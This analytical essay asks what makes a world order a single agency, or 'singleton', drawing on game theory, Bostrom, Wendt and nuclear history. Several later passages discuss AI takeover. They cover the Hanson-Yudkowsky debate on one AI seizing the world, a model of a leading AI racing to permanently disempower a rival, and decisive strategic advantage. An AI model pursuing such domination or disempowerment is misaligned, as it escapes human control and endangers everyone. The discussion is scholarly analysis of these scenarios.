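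Suppose two rescue crews on opposite sides of a strait both want only to save as many lives as possible. They have no radio, and each sees only the weather on its own side, which is clear half the time, regardless of the weather on the other side. If both sides are clear and both crews go out, together they save 12 people. If a crew goes out in any other circumstances, its four members drown.

Without a radio, the crews do best if each goes out whenever its own side is clear. A quarter of the time, both go and save 12 people. Half the time, one goes alone and four people die. On average, they save a net 12/4 − 4/2 = 1 life. With a radio, they would go only when both sides were clear and would save 3 on average. If each crew had more than six members and no radio, they would do best never to go out. The crews have no conflict of interest, so the whole shortfall without a radio comes from what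 they don't know.

The crews must also settle on their rule beforehand. The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser write that members of a team have an automatic incentive to cooperate because they share all their interests. But in their description of the theory, a central authority formulates the strategies that members follow. It considers what information each member is likely to receive, then specifies what messages each should send and what each should do. The members may need no further orders once the rules are in place. Still, the standard model of agents who share a goal includes somebody who decides how they will pursue it.

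Finding the best rules can be very difficult. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* mentions an early result by Radner that linear rules are best if all the uncertainties follow bell curves and the costs are quadratic. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists think such problems have no fast general solution method. Agents with the same goal might therefore settle for different approximate answers that are each reasonable but incompatible.

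### Agencies without a shared goal

A singleton doesn't need shared goals. Bostrom's democratic world republic would presumably resemble a liberal democratic state on a larger scale. Such a state has one budget and one foreign policy, even though its citizens disagree about taxes, religion and who should govern, and its parties spend much of their time trying to defeat one another.

Many citizens probably do share the goal of keeping the constitution, as a defender of the test could point out, but others obey from habit or fear of the police, and some would overthrow the constitution if they could. The state can act as one agent as long as enough people comply, whatever their reasons. In the case of the dictator whose subordinates all hate him, even this shared goal is missing, yet the regime can fight a war.

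The defender might answer that all the powerful actors do share a goal, because only the dictator is powerful. But this makes the test trivial, since any single actor shares its own goals. We would have to work out who holds power before applying the test, and by then we would already know that there was a single agency. Agents with different goals can also choose to become a single agency, for example by building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals.

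### Copies of one mind

Copies of a single mind are the most likely candidates for agents with identical rankings. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, hypothetical computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to do those people's work. Their owners could copy them as easily as any other software.

Copying a mind doesn't by itself produce shared goals in the strict sense. If the original cares mainly about its own survival, each copy will care mainly about its own, and the copies will be like Francis and Charles. Shulman describes how this might change. Suppose an emulation, A, makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. A would want B and C to care equally about each other, and would have a reason to train them to do so even if A had at first cared only about its own future selves.

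Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thinks competition would favour such groups. An employer could save a worker's state when it was most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Self-concerned copies would rather escape, while members of a superorganism would accept deletion.

Deletion also keeps the copies' values the same. Copies start with identical motives, which testers can examine at length, but experience might gradually change them. Replacing each copy with a fresh one after a brief run leaves little time for that. Shulman concludes that any number of copies could share the same stable motives and solve collective action problems without legal enforcement. For example, a superorganism with a valuable skill could limit its own numbers to keep its earnings high, whereas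 a software company would need the courts to stop unlicensed copying.

The stable values in this argument depend on somebody deciding which saved state to restore and when, and whether to include something a copy has learned in the next version. Shulman also imagines the copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, all of which have chains of command. The copies' loyalty would make these organisations much cheaper and safer to run, but it would not let a copy in the police force know what a copy in the army was about to do.

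Shulman relies even less on shared goals when he explains how superorganisms might form a singleton. He imagines two mutually distrustful states, each with a government made up of copies from a different superorganism. They agree to restrict dangerous technology and send inspection teams with members from both lineages. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, so they can't pass on secrets in code, but any of them can raise the alarm about a violation. Shulman suggests that a larger system of this kind could produce a global singleton. Inspection and punishment would hold it together even though its members had different values.

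Wei Dai, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that large companies have many advantages, but their growth is limited because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were copies of one AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, most of this cost would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

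Dai argues that these savings are possible because copies with the same values could ask one another for whatever they needed to know and trust the answers. In an ordinary market, buyers won't tell a monopolist the most they would pay. The monopolist therefore can't charge each buyer slightly less than that amount, and some worthwhile sales never happen. Companies also spend money on checking whether their employees are working. Dai also thinks that AGIs have an advantage over Shulman's emulations. A business that gave each job to the best emulation for it would end up with copies of different people, who would have different values, while copies of an AGI could probably specialise and keep their original values.

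Dai assumes that the copies can communicate easily. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments. When he worked in large companies, he wanted what the company wanted, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Dai replied that a company could let its divisions work almost as separate firms, with a chief executive looking for the rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests are the larger problem. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* argues instead that the difficulty is usually a lack of information. For example, people who make doilies know that somebody wants to buy doilies, but they still have to find the buyers.

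Dai's reply may well be right about companies, but it reintroduces a chief executive, so the copies form a single agency because they have a common head as well as common values. Dai also goes too far in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* by including inferior equilibria "in general" among the costs that copies would avoid. If both players choose B in Hi-Lo, they are in an inferior equilibrium even though their interests are identical, and they need a message or team reasoning to get out of it.

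Dai had some doubts himself, because Robin Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked Hanson what factors besides shared values affect coordination and got no answer. Those factors would include ties between plans, uncertainty about how others will reason, and information that arrives in different places.

### From having a reason to unite to being united

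The best defence of the shared-goals test starts from the fact that all of these obstacles are much smaller than the ones rivals face. Agents who share goals have strong reason to build a procedure for acting together, and none of them would gain by cheating on it. The ten agents in the matching game need just one message. The rescue crews need only a radio, and neither would lie over it. Bostrom is discussing sufficiently advanced cultures, which presumably have better means of communication. On this view, a world whose values had converged would have a decision procedure almost as soon as it needed one, and it would be pedantic to deny that it was already a singleton.

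Some philosophers hold that morality or reason requires cooperation, which would strengthen the defence. Gold and Sugden cite Donald Regan, who held that each of us ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences. If the converged cultures all accepted Regan's theory, their shared values would include a duty to form a team. Susan Hurley proposed that we consider which units of agency are possible, ask which would be best, and help to create that one.

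The defence works well as a prediction but is less convincing as an account of what makes an agency single. Hurley's advice is useful only because the best unit may not exist yet. A town whose residents all want a fire brigade doesn't have one until they organise it, and a fire may break out before they do.

Two civilisations could have identical values but be so far apart that neither can ever affect the other. If shared goals were enough, they would be one agency, but Bostrom says that singletons out of causal contact with one another are separate. We could limit the test to actors who are in contact, which seems reasonable for a test of world orders. But then contact must help make them one agency, by giving them the chance to exchange information and settle on a plan.

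Two colonies fifty light years apart would be an intermediate case, since each would wait a century for the answer to a question. They could follow rules agreed on in advance, like the rescue crews, and might do very well. But on anything the rules didn't cover, each would have to decide alone for a hundred years, and they might decide differently.

Agents with every reason to build a decision procedure may also disagree about which one to build. Radner's teams have common beliefs as well as common interests, while Bostrom's cultures need only have common values. In the council that contradicted itself over the banned weapon, a vote on the premises led to intervention and a vote on the conclusion did not. Members who disagree about the facts could therefore prefer different voting rules, even if they all want only what is best for the world. They would probably reach a compromise, but until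 they did, they would have no common decision about the weapon.

Kant adds that even if all rational beings agreed completely about what pleased them and how to get it, their unanimity would be "only contingent". He was explaining why such agreement couldn't be a moral law, but its contingency is also a practical problem. If only agreement unites the converged cultures, they stop being one agency when one of them changes its mind. A republic can remain one agency when its citizens change their minds, because it can hold another vote.

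## Unity as the capacity to enforce

A vote settles an issue only if the losing side complies with the result. The enforcement test is therefore whether some body or arrangement can make every actor comply with its rules.

The state is the obvious model for such a body. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He defined states by their use of force because he thought their aims could not define them. A singleton can also have almost any goal, so it makes sense to judge its unity by what it can make others do.

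### Wendt's world state

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) extends Weber's definition to the globe. He argues that weapons will keep getting more destructive, and that people and groups will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals with enforceable rights. He concludes that these pressures will together produce a world state, and guesses that it will emerge within a century. This prediction is much more controversial than his account of what would count as a world state.

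Wendt says that three things would have to change. States would have to expect to settle their disputes peacefully and no longer routinely see one another as physical threats. If one attacked anyway, the others would have to treat a threat to one as a threat to all. Finally, states would need a procedure for making binding decisions about organised violence, and world society would have to accept that procedure as legitimate.

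The first two changes alone would produce a system of collective security. Each country would still decide for itself whether to help a victim, and could leave the system and arm itself for an attack. In a world state, cooperation would be compulsory.

In Wendt's view, a world state would not need a single army, because national armies could carry out its operations as subcontractors as long as some structure could command and enforce a collective response. It would not need a single leader either, since broad public deliberation could produce its decisions if they were binding. *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015), a later talk, describes an even more limited world state. The 190 or so existing states would keep control of taxation, education and culture, and would give up only the right to decide for themselves when national security justifies killing people.

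The main objection is that a world full of national armies is not a state, because a strong country could ignore the central authority whenever it liked. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets a stricter standard for world government that includes the complete disarmament of states, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership. By this standard, Wendt's world state looks more like an alliance than a state.

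Under Weber's definition, a state has a monopoly on legitimate force if other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits, so it does not have to own every weapon. Wendt points out that each of the fifty American states has its own police and National Guard, yet people still regard the United States as one country.

This is a good answer about who has the right to use force, but the enforcement test is about capacity. In 1861, the militias of the seceding states fought against the federal government. A world state that relied on national armies would face the same danger, especially if one country had half the world's military strength and the others could not agree whether to confront it. Whether it passed the test would depend on what those armies would do if the world government ordered them to act against a great power.

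The test also doesn't specify which rules the body must enforce. A body whose only rule standardised the size of envelopes would pass if it could make everyone comply, but nobody would call it a singleton. Wendt's smaller world state enforces a far more important rule. But it could stop every war and still have no authority over fishing or pollution, and it would lack the power of taxation that Bostrom lists among a singleton's powers.

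### Who makes the enforcers comply?

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people should obey a common power because otherwise they would live in fear of one another. Wendt points out that using this argument to explain how a state could arise leads to an infinite regress. The common power consists of soldiers and police, who are armed and therefore dangerous to one another. If they need a higher power to keep them in order, that power will have its own soldiers and police, who will need a higher power in turn.

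Wendt's solution is that people come to identify with the group and willingly put its judgment above their own. Game theory offers another solution, in which a general's power can be an equilibrium, like the outcome of a market. Each soldier may obey because he expects the rest to obey and to punish him if he doesn't. If they all expected a mutiny, the general's orders would have no effect.

If mutual expectations keep an army in line, they might also keep a population in line without a general. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code depends on this possibility.

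### Preventing, punishing and making rules

"Enforcement" can refer to the capacity to prevent violations, to punish them, or to decide what counts as one. A bank vault prevents theft, a court punishes thieves, and a parliament can decide that copying someone's software is theft. A world order could have any of these capacities without the others.

Prevention works even on people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom gives an extreme example in an endnote to his 2004 essay on human evolution, where he asks how a singleton that colonised space could enforce its laws over cosmic distances. He suggests that it could send out only colonists who fundamentally want to obey its basic laws and to ensure that their descendants do too. As technology improved, its laws could require stricter checks on each new generation, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

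Punishment works only if the offender minds being punished and someone is left to carry it out. It can't stop a person who is willing to die from releasing a disease that kills everyone. Punishment doesn't require a single agency, since two nuclear powers can each punish the other for an attack.

Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts the case for a Weberian world state with the political scientist Daniel Deudney's proposal to prevent nuclear war through mutual restraint, an internal balance of power and strong arms control institutions. Such an order might be very good at stopping one kind of violation without any general power to make rules.

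Today's states are closer to the opposite case, because they can write a treaty about any new problem but nobody can make a great power sign it. Korab-Karpowicz (2018), in *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*, defends this kind of order, which the international relations scholar Hedley Bull called "a society without a government". Its members recognise obligations to one another and rely on international law, diplomacy and the balance of power.

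### A code that enforces itself

Bostrom thinks that self-interest could spread his moral code to everyone once enough people follow it. For example, suppose that people meet in pairs to play the disarmament game and can see who follows the code. Mutual cooperation brings each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Followers cooperate with one another and defect against outsiders, who also defect. An outsider then gets 1 from every meeting, while a follower gets an average of 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the population that follows the code.

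If obeying the code also reduces a follower's payoff by 0.5 per meeting, perhaps because it demands fasting or tithes, joining is worthwhile only if 2*s* is more than 0.5. The code will therefore die out if less than a quarter of the population follows it, and spread to everyone if more than a quarter does.

An impostor does best of all, by passing for a follower of the code and getting 5 from cheating the real followers. To deter impostors, the code must make cheating lower their later payoffs. Suppose that the same two players meet repeatedly, and that each values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now. This discount factor is lower for impatient players and for players who may never meet again. Both players cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever.

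A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. The threat of punishment is also credible, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too.

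But a cheat may escape notice, for example by hiding a few bombs. Suppose that each violation comes to light with probability *q*. If it does, both players defect from the next round on, and if it doesn't, they carry on cooperating. A player who cheats once gets 5 now and can then expect an average of *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 2*q* in every later round. The condition becomes

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*(3 − 2*q*)/(1 − *δ*).

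Multiplying by 1 − *δ* again gives 3 ≥ 5 − 2*δ*(1 + *q*), so *δ* must be at least 1/(1 + *q*). The threshold is 1/2 again if every violation is detected, and rises to 0.8 if only a quarter are. Planning to cheat repeatedly doesn't help, because a player who gets away with it once faces the same choice in the next round.

The length of a round determines how demanding these thresholds are. Suppose a government values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and each round ends with an inspection. If inspectors always find hidden bombs, an inspection every thirteen years is enough to deter cheating, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51. If inspectors have only a one-in-four chance of finding the bombs, they must come at least every four years.

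Permanent punishment also means that a single mistake can end cooperation for good. If each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, cooperation will last only a hundred rounds on average, even if nobody ever cheats.

### When strangers do the punishing

These calculations assume that the same two players keep meeting. A worldwide code has to work among billions of people, any two of whom may meet only once, so the victim of a cheat may never be able to retaliate. The economist Michihiro Kandori addressed this problem in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, members of a fixed population meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma.

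Kandori first supposed that players know only what has happened to them. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who cheats or meets a cheat then defects against everybody. After a single defection, the number of defectors at first roughly doubles each round, so in a population of a thousand, most people will be defecting after about ten rounds. A patient player won't cheat, because the collapse in cooperation would eventually hurt them too.

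For this to work, people who have met a cheat must be willing to defect against the people they meet next. They might prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the collapse of cooperation. Kandori showed that they will defect if they would lose enough by cooperating with someone who is defecting. But a single mistake can eventually destroy cooperation throughout the population.

Kandori's other solution gives each player a visible label showing whether they are in good standing. A cheat loses good standing. Strangers then defect against the cheat without losing their own standing, and the cheat regains good standing by cooperating through a fixed period of punishment.

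With the payoffs used here, one round of punishment can be enough to deter a lone cheat. Cheating brings in 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the cheat gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if 3*δ* is at least 2, which requires a discount factor *δ* of at least 2/3. That is stricter than the 1/2 required with permanent punishment, but a mistake no longer ends cooperation for good.

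This version is very close to Bostrom's code. A follower needs to know only the current standing of the person in front of them, and doesn't need a shared history or a police force. However, the model's labels are assumed to be accurate. In a real population, somebody would have to keep the records, and whoever did so could have a lot of power.

### An equilibrium in which nobody decides

Suppose the labels are accurate and everyone follows the code. The code binds the whole world, and anyone who broke it could expect punishment wherever they went. But nobody decides anything for the world as a whole, so it is not obvious that the world has an agency at the top.

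We can't dismiss the code just because it is an equilibrium. A dictator's power may be one too, if each subordinate obeys for fear of the others. But the subordinates support the dictator's authority to give orders, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas the followers of the code support a list of rules.

A pointless rule makes the difference clear. Suppose the code also requires both players to burn 1 of the 3 units they earn whenever they cooperate, and followers permanently shun anyone who refuses. Obedience now earns 2 per round. The best violation still earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so obedience is worthwhile if 2 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, which requires *δ* to be at least 3/4. Players who are patient enough could go on burning a third of their income forever, even if they all hated the rule.

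A parliament could also pass such a law, but could later repeal it. Under the code, anyone who stops burning income is a violator, and there is nobody to announce that the rule has changed. The incentives that sustain a useful rule can sustain a wasteful one equally well. The folk theorem, a general result of this kind in game theory, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a huge range of patterns of behaviour.

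Bostrom counts a code as a singleton only if it binds everyone and prescribes enough to make the whole world act together towards some goal. This excludes a code that tells people only to favour fellow followers. It would presumably also exclude the coordinated burning of income, which serves no goal.

A code with three rules might meet the condition: nobody may build nuclear weapons, nobody may use force against a person in good standing, and everyone must contribute to a common defence against asteroids. Suppose its followers keep the peace for a century and deflect two asteroids. An outside observer would see the world behave "roughly like a coherent agent", as the EA Forum wiki requires.

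Then somebody discovers how to make a deadly virus with ordinary laboratory equipment. Nearly everyone wants to respond, but some want to license the equipment, while others want to leave it unrestricted so that more people can work on vaccines. The code has no rule about viruses, and nobody has the authority to add one. If a group seizes the equipment by force, it violates the second rule and loses its good standing. Strangers will then punish its members, and if the code also penalises leniency, even people who approve of the seizure will have to join in. People are still enforcing the code perfectly, but doing so now obstructs a response to the danger.

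A defender of Bostrom could add a broader rule, such as "do whatever is necessary to protect the world", but its vagueness would weaken the enforcement that made the code attractive. Followers who disagree about what is necessary will also disagree about who has broken the rule, and punishment by strangers works only if they can tell who deserves it.

Another possibility is a code so detailed that it prescribes the right response to every danger. Its followers might act just as a wise world government would, and it would seem petty to deny that they had a single agency. But whoever wrote the code would have to foresee every future discovery, including those that would make its rules harmful.

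Customs also change without a legislature, as languages do. A code might gradually gain a rule about viruses as more people shunned those who kept dangerous equipment. If the change responded to the danger, it could even be a rough way of making a decision. But it would probably be slow, and the first people to shun someone in good standing would look like violators of the code.

The best solution is a rule requiring followers to accept the result of some procedure, such as a vote or a ruling by a panel of judges. Strangers would then punish anyone who defied the result, just as they punish anyone who builds a nuclear weapon. This code would clearly have an agency at the top. It would also be much less exotic than Bostrom's example suggests, since it would amount to a world government that relied on its citizens instead of a police force to enforce its decisions.

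### The nearly invisible enforcer

Bostrom's discreet machine, "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", is definitely in charge, which at first makes it seem the opposite of the code. But people living under the machine might see less of it than the code's followers see of one another's punishments.

Two different machines would fit this description. One has a permanent list of forbidden acts and stops anyone who tries to commit them. The other enforces the same list but also monitors for new dangers and can add to the list in response. As long as no new danger appeared, people living under them could not tell the two machines apart.

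The machine with the permanent list is still an agent in List and Pettit's sense, because it detects violations wherever they occur and acts to stop them, much as the robot in their example sets cylinders upright. But if the virus isn't on its list, the machine will do nothing about it. People would have to respond themselves, and if they lived in two rival blocs, they might respond in incompatible ways. Such a world has a single agency for the matters on the list and is multipolar for everything else.

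Bostrom probably has in mind a machine that does more than check a list, since he suggests that the superintelligence might increase the diversity of its population if that helped it achieve its goals. In his 2004 essay, he also writes that a minimalist singleton could allow novelty and experiments because it would "retain the capacity to intervene at a later stage" if they threatened its constitution. Such a singleton has discretion, meaning that it can decide new questions and change existing rules, even if it hardly ever does. A machine that rarely intervenes can therefore be a clearer case of a singleton than a strict code that governs its followers' whole day.

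### Hanson and Yudkowsky on singletons

In November 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI might improve itself so quickly that it could take over the world. They also discussed whether the world needs a singleton, or only rules that nobody can break. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton. Hanson thought that if everything was at stake, this amounted to "total war", and it hardly mattered whether the winner shot the losers or starved them. Yudkowsky replied that having the option does not imply using it to hurt anyone, and that some possible agents would take control and then let people live as they liked.

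Yudkowsky feared a future without a singleton because agents that could all attack one another would spend enormous resources on defence and race to seize whatever nobody owned yet. He also argued that any world that successfully prohibits slavery must be able to stop people from using their computing power to enslave other minds.

Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what sort it was, but he was wary of the war that might be needed to create it. He said that announcing a plan to take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if the plan had no chance of succeeding. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how a singleton might come about.

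One of Yudkowsky's examples combines enforcement with discretion. He imagined a "galactic operating system" in which an 80% majority of the population controls the root account, the account that can change anything on a computer. An operating system usually blocks a program from opening a forbidden file rather than punishing it afterward. The galactic version would prevent violations in the same way, and the voters could change what it allowed.

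The larger the majority needed to change the rules, the less discretion the voters have. If 75% of them wanted new restrictions on viruses, the restrictions would pass under a simple-majority rule, but if the threshold were above 75%, the system would go on enforcing the old rules. If every change had to be unanimous, a single objector could block it, and a large population would find the rules almost as hard to change as a code that nobody can amend. There is no sharp point at which discretion disappears. Constitutional limits of this kind also affect who has the final say.

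Yudkowsky concluded that a satisfactory future needs, "if not a singleton", certain stable properties that hold everywhere, enough to prevent wasteful races and hidden cruelty. A code that cannot be amended, or a machine that enforces a permanent list of rules, could provide these properties. That might be all Yudkowsky wanted, and for some purposes it might be safer than an agency that could change its mind. But because he distinguished these properties from a singleton, his conclusion allows for a world that has excellent rules but no single agency to decide anything the rules don't cover.

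### An alliance that enforces basic laws

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom seems at first to require less of a singleton. He imagines a war for resources among agents that can permanently and verifiably commit to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Because nobody in the winning coalition can change sides, its members are safe from one another. Bostrom writes that this alliance would be a global regime that could enforce basic laws on its members, which would make it "a kind of singleton".

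Bostrom says the alliance must prevent any internal challenge to its constitution as well as enforce basic laws. The agents living under the alliance would continue to evolve, and without a coordinated policy they might eventually overthrow it. He suggests that the alliance might tax some kinds of agent more heavily than others and ban the most dangerous kinds. If it only enforced basic laws, the alliance would be no more of a decision-maker than the code with three rules.

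The members could not settle all of this when they formed the alliance, because they would not yet know which kinds of agent would appear or which would be dangerous. Members permanently committed to a fixed list of banned kinds could remain loyal to one another and still be helpless against a dangerous kind missing from the list. To be as stable as Bostrom requires, they would also have to commit to a way of adding to the list.

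## Unity as the absence of effective rivals

Bostrom's alliance has to watch for dangerous new kinds of agent because one might grow strong enough to overthrow it. The no-rivals test treats security against overthrow as the mark of a single top agency. A world passes if no other actor within reach can threaten that agency or block its plans.

### Three strengths of the test

The test has three versions, which differ in strength. In the present version, no other actor can currently threaten the top agency. In the impossibility version, no such actor could arise. In the prevention version, the top agency could stop any rival that began to arise.

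Suppose a king rules the only town on a remote island, where everyone else lives in scattered families. He has no rival at present. If the island's only weapons are swords he salvaged from a shipwreck, and there is no metal to make more, nobody could become a rival either. But he owes this to the island's geology, and he may not know how to deal with a rebellion. If another ship full of swords runs aground on the far side of the island, his rule will depend on whether his guards get there first.

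An agency can also satisfy the prevention version but not the impossibility version. For example, a police state may face a new conspiracy every year and break up each one.

The first of Bostrom's two powers is the ability to prevent threats, which a ruler who merely has no enemies might lack. Bostrom describes how an agency that had gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas that mattered most for its security. His proviso about the superintelligent machine, that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, is closer to the version discussed in this section.

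Bostrom writes of preventing "any" threats, which can't mean every conceivable one. There might always be a conspiracy that the police miss, so a literal reading would make a singleton impossible. It is more sensible to ask whether the agency could stop any rival with a realistic chance of arising, given the technology of the time, which makes the test a matter of degree.

### Decisive strategic advantage

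Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes this definition and replaces it with a more specific one, in which an agent has this advantage if it has effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents.

A case can meet one definition but not the other. A conqueror may win because the defenders never think of the one tactic that would have stopped him. His lead was large enough for domination, but he could not have countered that tactic. A country with an impenetrable shield can counter every attack, but it might not be able to make anyone abroad pay taxes. Whether it meets Takahashi's definition depends on whether refusing to pay counts as a move.

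A countermeasure is also of little use if it comes too late. In rock-paper-scissors, every move has one that beats it, but a player who must choose at the same time as a random opponent wins only a third of the time. Takahashi therefore emphasizes prediction. To stay dominant, an agent must be able to predict what the others will do over a period longer than their reaction time plus the time messages take to travel.

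Takahashi doubts that a slight advantage in prediction would be enough for reliable dominance. Many problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so large increases in computing power bring only small improvements. If each further step of looking ahead doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as powerful as its rival can look only about ten steps further. He concludes that reliable dominance would require overwhelming superiority in computing power, but allows that an agent could gain a temporary lead by chance and make it decisive before the others caught up.

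The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled this kind of race in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The first AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower the second. The second starts later and needs some time to prepare a defence. In the simplest version of the model, the first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

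If an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes three, the leader wins if its head start is more than three months. The time each AI needs to become powerful doesn't matter, because it is the same for both.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the United States could have used the four years in between to create a singleton. One option discussed at the time was to build up the arsenal, then threaten a nuclear attack and, if necessary, carry it out.

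The arsenal was very small for most of this period. The table gives the official count from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) and a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield in megatons | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
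| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

In both series, most of the growth comes in the last two years. The United States had few of the weapons during the first half of its monopoly.

The United States also had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, calls the monopoly a "paper tiger". In 1947, the air force had only 22 bombers that could carry atomic bombs, and its information about Soviet targets was often out of date. A war plan from that year called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow, and assumed that at least a hundred would be available. Some targets were too far away for the bombers to return, so their crews would have had to fly one-way missions. The Soviet Union and its allies in Eastern Europe had 250 divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 on the Western side.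 Even if the bombs had destroyed those cities, the Soviet army might have occupied Western Europe.

The atomic monopoly also did not make the Soviet Union comply with American demands. In September 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling, but their conference ended without an agreement.

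In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the lag was about four years. But after its first test, the Soviet Union needed time to build enough bombs to retaliate. The American lead in usable weapons may therefore have been greatest just after the monopoly ended, since the official count of American bombs rises to 299 in 1950 and 438 in 1951. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured an immediate attack in 1950: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" According to a comment on the online discussion *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the Soviet Union could have retaliated effectively by 1953, and the opportunity had gone.

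Nobody can know whether an attack would have worked. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of a huge territory and more than twenty million people in the war against Germany, which suggests that a few dozen bombs would not have been enough, though a few hundred might have been. The outcome depended on the size of the American arsenal relative to the Soviet Union's ability to absorb an attack or retaliate. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to NNSA's fact sheet *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). Although this was 184 times the number in 1949, the United States was further from world domination than before.

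The same comment suggests that the United States held back because killing millions of people in anything but self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. On this view, whether a lead is decisive depends partly on the values of whoever has it. A defender of Bostrom could reply that the powers he lists are abilities, which an agency may leave unused. That is a fair reply about taxation, which a government can forgo this year and still impose the next, but an agency that doesn't stop a rival may lose the ability to do so, as the United States did.

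The world was not a singleton in 1948, even if the United States could have conquered it then. Stalin ran the Soviet Union independently of the United States, which would have had to win a third world war to change that. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to gain supremacy, which is different from a singleton's first power, the ability to keep it.

### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

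When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became the world's only superpower. Political scientists who study this period distinguish between having no equal and being in charge.

In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009), "unipolarity" refers only to how resources are distributed among states. A pole is a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their ends and that excels in all of them, including population, territory, wealth, military strength and the competence of its institutions. A world with one such state is unipolar. "Hegemony" and "empire" refer to political relationships and degrees of influence. In 2006, the United States accounted for 46% of the world's military spending and more than a quarter of its economic output. These figures make the world of 2006 unipolar,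 but they don't measure how often other countries did what the United States wanted.

The political scientist Monteiro draws similar lines in *Unrest Assured*. An empire denies that its subjects are legally equal states, whereas a unipolar world is still a system of such states. A unipolar world is also anarchic, because the strongest state can't exert control everywhere and the others may pursue their own policies, especially on issues that matter more to them than to it. If the strongest state came to control how all the others behaved abroad, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy. Many writers use "hegemon" more loosely, for any state that is far stronger than the others but does not govern them.

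A hegemon in the loose sense may have no competitor for world leadership and still face states it can't defeat. Monteiro calls states "major powers" if they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, even against the strongest state. He lists the eight nuclear powers other than the United States, including North Korea. Weaker states can also cause trouble. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended in 1989, a far greater share than in its earlier history. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state without an equal can simply tell the others what to do.

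A rival can also emerge through a change in alliances, even if nobody builds new capabilities. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, notes that two worlds with the same distribution of power can have different numbers of poles, depending on who is allied with whom. In his model, agents use their power to help or harm one another, and a hegemon has to stop its subordinates from combining against it.

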